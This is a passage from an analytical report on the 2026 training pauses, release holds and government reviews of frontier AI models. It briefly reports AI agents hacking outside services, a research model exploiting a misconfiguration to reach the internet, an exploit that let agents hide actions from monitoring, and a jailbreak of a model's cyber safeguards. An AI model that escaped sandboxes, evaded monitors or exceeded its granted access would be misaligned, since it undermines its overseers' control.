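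Only Anthropic's pretraining delay had a calendar date that outsiders knew in advance, and Anthropic may move that date back. OpenAI said its training pause was two weeks long, but announced it in the past tense. Its promise to open GPT-6 Astra to subscribers "over the coming days" was closer to a launch schedule than to a limit. Most of the other holds depend on the developer judging its own safeguards good enough, so they are evidence of whether developers wait until they are satisfied but very little evidence of whether they keep to a deadline.

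### Claude Mythos, from February to June

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and limited access to the partners in Project Glasswing. On 2 June, it wrote that it was working as quickly as it could towards a general release, which would need safeguards that it and, to its knowledge, all other developers had "yet to develop". On 9 June, it put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, on general sale.

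Anthropic's explanation of what had changed was mainly technical. It had tested a system that rerouted risky requests to Opus 4.8, which Axios reports cannot reason well enough to complete them. The company expected the system to divert fewer harmless requests as testing continued after the launch. The system mattered because a Mythos model had recently written an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows in 31 minutes.

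Anthropic must have been well advanced with the rerouting when it wrote that adequate safeguards did not exist, because a week is too short to build, test and launch such a product. Both statements can still be true. On 2 June Anthropic described the challenge as making safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to leave defenders alone. Rerouting gives up much of the precision. The public got Mythos-class ability in most subjects but Opus 4.8 for dangerous cyber work. On this reading, Anthropic dropped precision, the harder requirement, and kept strength, which matters most for safety. Anyone with an account can test that strength by trying to get past the safeguards.

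Neither announcement mentions a rival's release as a reason for the timing. Anthropic had another commercial motive, though no record connects it to the launch date. According to Tech Trenches, the company filed confidentially on 1 June for a share listing, eight days before the launch, and a company preparing to sell shares has good reason to want its best model on the market.

Amodei gave a longer history of the hold in October, when he replied to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic's response to a dispute over a draft AI bill. His reply listed nine decisions that he said had cost the company commercially. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February. Amodei wrote that by keeping them from general release until June, "we likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month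 model lead."

Counted from February, Anthropic's hold lasted between 101 and 128 days, depending on the exact start date. The public could observe only the last 63 days. Some of the earlier weeks were probably not a hold, because any developer needs time to test a new model and prepare it for customers. Caution therefore probably added somewhat less than the four months Amodei's account implies, though outsiders can't tell how much less.

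His claim about the lead is plausible but needs qualifying. According to Axios, Anthropic said when Fable 5 came out that the model outscored competing models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on all benchmarks. If so, the company had given up months of sales while nobody could match its product, yet it was still ahead when sales began. Restricting customer access also still lets a developer's own staff use the model, so it may slow research less than it slows revenue.

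The hold was also becoming less useful to defenders. Tech Trenches writes that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Constantin reports that by October Anthropic considered the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly equal to Mythos at cyber exploits. In June the company had expected many rivals to reach the Mythos class within 6 to 12 months, and one came close in this skill in about four. Holding Mythos-class models back until the autumn would have delayed the most capable attackers less each month, as Commey's model of substitutes predicts.

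### OpenAI's training pauses in August

OpenAI first held back models after its own agents hacked Hugging Face and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), four other services. The company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then decided whether each job was safe to restart.

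On 18 August OpenAI disclosed two further holds on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. It had paused this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for customers while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI first wanted to use smaller runs and evaluations to check how the model behaved, whether the safeguards worked and how reliably the model did what people intended.

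OpenAI listed the kinds of evidence it wanted but set no pass mark. The company's *Path to Astra* says the run started ten days later, on 28 August. Ten days may have been enough to finish evaluations that were already under way, but outsiders can't tell because OpenAI published neither the date the hold began nor the results that ended it. Researchers from METR and Redwood were inside the company until 11 August, but they were there to review its monitoring system.

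OpenAI wrote in *Pacing our model development*, an issue of its policy newsletter, that the two holds were "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products." Many jobs involving its model Astra stopped for longer. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level of cyber ability and began to require extra monitoring whenever the model ran with tools. By 18 August it also required its strictest security safeguards for Astra jobs, and a significant number were still paused until they could move to safer systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. It wrote that the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for either.

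The same announcement includes a much shorter hold that has a time limit. If OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, even if they are still unsure whether the breach is real. In most of the year's holds, by contrast, the developer could resume if it judged unclear evidence favourably. The weakness is that staff have to carry out the pause, possibly in the middle of an expensive run.

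### GPT-6 Astra and the September pause

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after rating it Critical for cyberattacks. Its launch announcement of 3 September, *GPT-6 Astra*, limited the model at first to certain organisations and said that paying ChatGPT users would get it over the coming days. They seem to have got it within about a week. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports on 11 September that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, to keep enough capacity for existing ones. The lasting restriction was that OpenAI reserved the model's full cyber abilities for vetted users.

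Later that month a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, an incident that Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) dates to 20 September. By 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and would not run them with tools during the pause. This was the broadest of its pauses. Competitors were launching products at the time, with Anthropic releasing Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announcing Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

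Training resumed on 1 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The pause lasted 11 days if it began with the incident and 6 if it began on 25 September. Before restarting, OpenAI barred internet access from training and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed.

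Outside evidence supports part of that account. During the exercise, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and Brotli's maintainers have since released updated versions and published a record of the flaw. The search was evidently serious enough to find a real weakness, but this doesn't show that the repaired environments are secure. In their separate summer review, METR and Redwood had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches when they published on 22 October.

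OpenAI was also working on a more formal condition for resuming training. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a complete argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called such cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify the practice, so the guidelines don't establish what requirements the training that resumed three days later had to meet.

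The public learned of the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. Until then, anyone relying on OpenAI's announcements would have thought its most capable models were still idle. The delay did no harm to a pause that OpenAI had undertaken alone, but it would have been serious in a reciprocal one, because a rival that had stopped in response would have kept waiting after OpenAI restarted.

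### What became of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the release had been planned for October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar." It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI needed to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. A model that keeps trying when blocked is useful to customers but also more likely to look for a way around a restriction.

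GPT-6.1 Astra apparently never reached customers. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) describes as the successor to September's GPT-6 Astra. A day later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company had held back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI had continued to sell the 6.1 generation through its cheaper line, since Mynavi News gives a price for GPT-6.1 Sol.

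OpenAI mostly restricted how GPT-6.2 Astra could be used. The model became available to developers and several classes of ChatGPT subscriber on the same day, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes it as a frontier model "for your hardest projects". According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI rated it Critical for cyberattacks and High for biology and chemistry. It was also the company's first public model rated High for self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded to these ratings with wider monitoring and stricter filters.

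It isn't clear whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a repaired version of 6.1 or a separately trained model. If it is a repaired version, OpenAI held the model back for 50 days, until it thought the model met its standard. If it is a separate model, OpenAI abandoned 6.1. Either way, OpenAI kept to its decision not to sell the version that had failed, even though Google and Anthropic released stronger products in the meantime. This is better evidence of restraint than a training pause, because anyone could see that GPT-6.1 Astra was not on sale.

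The evidence about OpenAI's motive is weaker. The company was short of computing power in September, which could also explain its decision. The released model was also cheaper to run than the September model. Mynavi News reports that an average task in one set of tests cost $4.00, down from $6.24. Nothing indicates that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of cost, and Jain's explanation fits the company's other problems that month, but only OpenAI has seen the test results.

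### Google's restricted launch

Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026) reports that Google also restricted access at first when it announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. A restricted launch is weak evidence of caution by itself, because a company may also limit early access when it is short of chips or wants a few customers to find the faults first. Unless the company states a reason and an end date, outsiders can't tell whether the restriction is a safety measure or part of an ordinary product launch.

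The launch did not lead to a long slowdown. Google rolled out four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, ending with Gemini 4 Neon, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile compilation of reactions to Anthropic's announcements. Those five weeks overlapped with OpenAI's hold on GPT-6.1 Astra and probably with the start of Anthropic's pretraining delay.

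### Anthropic's delayed training run and paused releases

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights and better alignment before training a more capable model. Scripps News reports that no incident caused the delay.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that during the pause Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving model capabilities to safety, security, monitoring and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were in the process of moving. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters. It had dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and was replacing outside software components with its own. All these figures come from the company,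 but moving staff is a real sacrifice because they can't improve the next model's capabilities while they work on security.

Anthropic did not stop all research that could make its models more capable. In the notes to his essay, Amodei acknowledged that smaller projects continued and would make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. A six-week delay in starting the run may therefore delay the finished model by less than six weeks. Separately, he had imposed a 14-day wait before a new frontier model could help with research on its successors.

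Anthropic had disclosed the pretraining delay earlier and more quietly. According to Tech Trenches, the company wrote in its share prospectus of 26 October that it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect the weights. Amodei later gave alignment as a second reason. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Because the company disclosed the decision before the November date arrived, Amodei did not invent it afterwards to explain a late run. Technical problems might still have delayed the run anyway.

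Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" and postponed some launches. The company had found that its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring and controls. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes both passages but says the release pause lasts six weeks. In the other accounts, the six weeks apply to pretraining, and the release pause has no stated length.

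The release pause is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. The pause may have started after that date, or it may apply only to models more capable than those two. Anthropic could clarify this by giving a start date and a capability threshold, without revealing anything useful to attackers.

### What holding back cost

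Both companies say their restraint hurt them commercially. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Neither company gives an amount, and both want credit for their caution, so conclusions about these losses should rest mostly on other evidence.

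Test scores offer some. After GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Fable 5.2 overtook it on some coding benchmarks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it on the overall index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and was cheaper per unit of text at its launch. On 17 November, Mynavi News reports, the index stood as follows:

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
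| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, about level with September's GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 |

OpenAI fell behind two rivals on at least some measures while it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, then passed Google's Carbon again with its next release. The hold could explain part of that gap, but nobody outside the company knows what GPT-6.1 Astra would have scored. OpenAI also cut Astra's standard prices by 20% in November. It may have been responding to Google's lower prices or passing on savings from a more efficient model.

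Anthropic still led the index after its pretraining run should have started. This is almost no evidence of how much the delay hurt the company, because the model it was waiting to train would not have been on sale in November anyway. If the delay causes Anthropic to lose its lead, that will happen when the model comes out later than planned. Google claims, and Freedom Bunker repeats, that Neon ranked first on Artificial Analysis' separate index of coding agents, but the pretraining delay can't have caused that, for the same reason. The paused releases could already be reducing Anthropic's sales, but the company has not named the models it postponed.

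There is even less evidence about customers' spending. Constantin reports Amodei's claim that rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biology safeguards to win business, which implies that some customers dislike the safeguards. In September OpenAI had too much demand and turned away new Pro subscribers. Neither example shows that customers moved their spending because a company held a model back. Sales figures from the day of a rival's launch would not show this either, since many customers try a new model without leaving the old one.

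The shortage of computing power also makes it harder to judge how much OpenAI lost by pausing in September. Chips that are no longer used for training can, at least in some cases, serve paying customers instead. If OpenAI used them that way, it lost research time but gained capacity it badly needed. Altman and Brockman don't mention this possibility when they describe what the company lost.

Investors did not visibly punish Anthropic for its delay. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches, but this is weak evidence of what investors thought about pretraining. The index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the end of that day, which forced index funds to buy it. The price had also been volatile. Scripps News reports that the company was worth $2 trillion at one point on 19 November, its first day of trading, and about $1.3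 trillion by the time of the essay eleven days later. Investors had also known of the delay since the prospectus. Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News, so it could afford a six-week delay more easily than most companies.

Uncertainty about rivals may trouble developers as much as the losses from holding a model back. Altman told staff in September that he was considering a voluntary pause with rival companies, Siddiqui reports, though agreement looked difficult. OpenAI paused alone later that month, after its own incident. In November Altman and Brockman complained that they were making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers kept to comparable standards. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, more knowledge of rivals' capabilities usually makes developers less careful. Altman and Brockman want to know about rivals' precautions instead,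 which could support restraint by assuring a cautious company that others are making similar sacrifices.

### The critics' case

Tech Trenches makes the fullest case against Anthropic's delay. The author objects that only Anthropic can check the dates and judge its own progress, and points out that the company kept releasing products. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and the 5.2 models came out ten days before the share listing. The author also finds it odd that Anthropic's four-month hold on Mythos was followed months later by a defensive post, while a six-week delay came with a campaign for legislation.

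The objection about products is accurate but shows less than the author suggests. Anthropic never promised to stop selling models, and Amodei calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says the company would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. A company that wants to slow the growth of capabilities has no particular reason to withdraw models it already considers safe. But the releases do show that Anthropic has mostly given up future capability and some launches, while still earning money from regularly updated products. Its decisions to hold models back don't yet show what it would do if waiting put that income at risk.

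The post also describes the timing of the announcements as suspicious, because they tended to fall close to product launches and financing events, but acknowledges having no proof that anyone planned it. With so many launches in a year, some overlap was inevitable. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi takes a more mixed view of Anthropic's record. He thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and at other times is constrained by circumstances in ways outsiders can't easily see. If he is right, a chief executive's own list of his company's sacrifices, like the one Amodei compiled in October, is a poor guide to how the company will behave next time.

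Amodei concedes much of the critics' point about verification. Tech Trenches quotes his statement that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", which he uses to argue for a law. The embedded evaluators could provide some verification sooner than a law could. Anthropic announced METR's team on 15 October, before the original start date for pretraining. If the team can see training schedules, METR could report whether Anthropic had planned a run for November and whether it waited until January. thezvi doubts that the evaluators have the full employee-like access they were promised, because companies still want to protect their intellectual property, and competitors would very much like to know the schedule of a frontier training run.

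## Release limits imposed or requested by governments

Anthropic and OpenAI could end most of the release limits they set themselves whenever they thought their safeguards were good enough. When a government sets a limit, the developer can't make that decision alone, and the government can in principle apply the same terms to the developer's rivals. In June 2026 the US administration used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of another model, and began designing a voluntary system for reviewing such models before release. Both companies complied. Competition had a more visible effect earlier, while officials were still deciding how strict the rules should be.

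### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It applies to "covered frontier models", defined as those whose advanced cyber capabilities reach a certain threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials and using a classified set of tests. The definition covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would apparently fall outside it.

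Trump gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model they are building is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners.

The government's early access under the order ends when partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, though news reports usually describe the period as 30 days before release. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer can offer less. The order sets no condition that a model must meet before release. Reviewers don't have to approve it, and a developer could release it even if it disliked their findings.

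The order also bars reading its section on frontier models as authority to require licensing or approval of new models. This reassured developers less than it might have, because another clause preserves the powers departments already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

The order also told officials to set up a clearing house to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. They were to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Commey's model suggests that a restriction could harm these kinds of organisation.

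Earlier drafts of the order seem to have been stricter. According to leaked accounts from May, described in ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*, developers would have had to hand over models 90 days before a public launch. Some companies reportedly argued for 14 days. A White House spokesperson called the reports speculation. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* says Trump pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it could make the United States less competitive in AI.

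The change from 90 days to 30 looks larger than it was, because the 90 days were counted back from public launch and the 30 from release to partners. The case is still fairly good evidence that competition weakened a limit, since people objected at the time that the limit would hurt competitiveness, and the final order was voluntary. The competition was between countries, though the companies that wanted a shorter period also had commercial reasons to ask for one.

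### What is known about the framework

A White House official told Semafor that the framework was finished on schedule. Officials briefed invited companies on 4 August, so it probably existed no later than three days after the due date. Outsiders can't check more than that because the administration has kept the text private. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not.

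The administration has officially confirmed little else. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said the administration was discussing next steps with "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three that had commented on a draft.

Most other details come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters after the briefing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account:

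- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two terms.
- The framework excludes open models and disclaims any restriction on them after release.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that keeps detailed logs of who uses it.
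- Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

Reviewers learn more about what customers will get, including the safeguards, when they test a nearly finished model. But by then the developer may have booked computing power and planned its launch, so any problem the reviewers find will be more expensive to fix.

Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) tentatively interprets this to mean that a company's own staff would have limited use of its model while the government evaluated it. The Blaze's opinion article *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) repeats this interpretation as fact.

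None of the three quotes the clause, and Axios' wording doesn't make clear whether the limit covers every copy of the model or only the one under review. Limiting only the copy under review would fit the executive order, which requires protection against insider risk and theft of intellectual property when the government gets access. Limiting every copy would put a hold on internal use and give companies a strong reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme, since their researchers could lose up to a month of work with their best model. Until the text is published, the claim is too uncertain to count as a government limit on internal use.

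### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied to people inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees.

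The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around the model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. Anthropic says weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration.

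Part of Anthropic's defence is that its classifiers are deliberately strict, so someone who gets slightly past them may reach only routine work blocked as a precaution. Anthropic put the Amazon findings in this category and said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a method that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities. If its tests are sound, the Amazon report was a weak reason to withdraw the whole model. But Anthropic ran those tests on its own product while trying to get it back on sale, and the government has not published its evidence.

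The models returned in stages. In a letter on 26 June, Commerce allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of US cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) reports that the letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, presumably because officials could approve a short list of users, whereas Fable 5 was open to anyone.

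On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The restriction lasted 18 days, and the public was without Fable 5 for about 19. These dates are better supported than those of most holds in 2026 because Anthropic and the government both confirmed the main steps and customers could see that the model was unavailable.

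The government published no conditions for lifting the order, so outsiders can't tell whether it did so because of Anthropic's new classifier, the company's promises or political pressure. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. The company also promised designated officials earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for government testing.

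Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not justify recalling a commercial product, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. It still supports a legal power to block unsafe deployments, if the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The administration's AI policy showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking," according to Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush and was quoted by CyberScoop.

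The suspension also affected only one company. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, although Anthropic said that model could do everything described in the Amazon report. Such an order delays one developer but doesn't address the collective problem that Anthropic had given as its reason for weakening its promise to pause. Anthropic's compliance is also little evidence of restraint under competition, since the company disagreed with the order but had to obey it.

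### Whether Commerce had the power

Commerce sent an "is informed" letter, a notice to a particular company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Lawfare explains that such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation would need. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Commerce cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter covered foreign nationals from all countries. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

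Neither provision settles whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. Commerce has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it.

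The essay argues that access to a model probably isn't a controlled release, even if foreign developers can extract the model's abilities through distillation. It compares distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. The rule on releases to foreigners excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though experts can sometimes recover the source code from it with a lot of work.

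Other lawyers disagreed about how weak the order was. Before the letter became public, Lawfare called the likely legal framework at least "facially plausible". Afterwards Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access. In May 2025 the administration had also rescinded what might have been a clearer legal route, a Biden administration rule that would have put model weights on the export control list.

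Legion Legaltech challenged the order in federal court on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week later, which made the legal question much less urgent. A developer that received a similar letter might have a reasonable case against it, but would probably have to keep its model offline while the case was decided.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was offline. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked the company to release the model first to a small set of partners. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

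The preview began on 26 June. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports around 20 partners and describes them as government-approved. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared their participation with the government, which doesn't establish who chose them. OpenAI made the models generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Chief executive Sam Altman had told staff he hoped for a wider release a "couple of weeks later", so the preview lasted about as long as he had hoped.

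An unnamed source told Axios that the government acted because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure that companies with such models had adequate safeguards. The source said Lutnick also wanted all the relevant parts of the government to have tested and approved the model. The claim about capability is consistent with OpenAI's own results, in which the largest version of GPT-5.6, Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits.

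OpenAI agreed to the preview but wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". It argued that the arrangement kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners, and said it was accepting a short delay as the best route to a wide release. In its statement, OpenAI didn't weigh what defenders lose by waiting against what they gain when attackers have to wait too.

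OpenAI wrote that it phased the release partly because tests can't capture every way people might use a model. It also planned to use the preview to find out whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work. The company might therefore have staged the release for some days even without the government's request, so the government may have delayed it by less than 13 days.

Those 13 days came after partners got the model, while the 30 days in the executive order come before, so the two cannot be compared to judge how much of its allowance the government used. The order sets no limit on the length of a partner stage, and OpenAI did not disclose how long officials had the model before 26 June. According to Axios' source, the company had been working with the administration on the release since before the order of 12 June, which came 27 days before general availability.

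| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Framework under the June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Binding licence requirement | Request | Voluntary |
| Who had to wait | Foreign nationals by law, everyone in practice | Everyone except about 20 partners | Trusted partners, then the public |
| Length | 18 days until Commerce lifted it | 13 days | Up to 30 days before partners get the model |
| Published exit condition | None | None | None in the order |
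| Who can confirm the dates | The company, Commerce and customers | Partners and customers | Only those involved in a review |

Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. It was legally voluntary, but the government had forced a rival to shut down its best model two weeks earlier, so OpenAI could easily imagine what might follow a refusal. OpenAI kept waiting after Fable 5 returned on 1 July, which shows that a developer can comply with a request for at least eight days while a close competitor is on sale. This is weak evidence of whether developers would accept a longer delay from a government that had not recently compelled one of them to act.

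### Reviews since August

OpenAI's later flagship, GPT-6 Astra, seems to have gone through review under the framework. CBS News reports that Altman said the company had submitted it. OpenAI released the model to selected organisations on 3 September, about a month after officials briefed companies on the framework. Without the submission date, outsiders cannot tell whether the government used its full 30 days. They also do not know what it found.

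CBS News also reports that companies don't have to disclose whether they took part. A developer could decline a review, or release its model before the review ended, without any public record. The lack of known refusals is therefore very weak evidence that developers comply. The government could fix this by publishing each model's name and the dates its review began and ended, without revealing any test results.

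The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so it gives the government no new power to delay a release. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Anthropic wants a much stronger measure, a statutory power to block unsafe deployments. The proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to using a new model to help build the next one, not to its release.

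### Incumbents, secrecy and foreign rivals

Smaller developers worry that the framework will favour the companies that helped to shape it. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Companies outside the briefing don't know the terms on which they could submit a model. Nolan adds that customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved", although the framework apparently offers reviews, not approvals.

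The reply is that most small companies have no model to submit, because only the most capable ones qualify. The delay therefore falls on the leading companies, and Nolan reports the view that exempting open-weight models could help companies trying to catch up. This reply answers the complaint about the burden well, but not the complaint about information. A company approaching the threshold needs to know the procedure before it gets there, and large developers also help choose the partners that receive early access.

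People who want more regulation and people who want less both criticize the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a rulebook for protecting the public can't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put oversight in a civilian-led system, wants AI governance out of the national security agencies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

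The White House did not answer Semafor's questions about its reasons. Classifying the tests could be justified, since a developer that knew the exact threshold might train a model to score just below it. As with developers' own limits, secrecy about the timetable, each side's duties or the rules on staff access is harder to justify. Thierer's description overstates the order itself, which forbids officials to treat it as authority for licensing. It better fits the events of the summer, when one company needed a licence and another waited for officials who wanted to have "approved" its model.

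The Blaze objects that a pause gives China time to steal American models or overtake them, though it accepts that a review gives institutions time to fix their weaknesses. The risk of theft is a reason to protect the model during the review, but a thief can also steal a model that is already on sale. The risk of being overtaken depends on whether the developer keeps working on its next model while officials test the current one. If it does, each release arrives up to 30 days later, but the delays don't add up from one model to the next. If the review stops staff from using the model, the delays could add up, which is another reason the disputed report about employees matters.

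Nolan points out that the framework apparently leaves out the releases that worry Washington most, the open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. A voluntary American scheme would have little influence over those companies anyway. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so a 30-day review of an American model can still give defenders some useful time. It would give them much less if that gap shrank to a few weeks.

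### The European Union's powers and postponed dates

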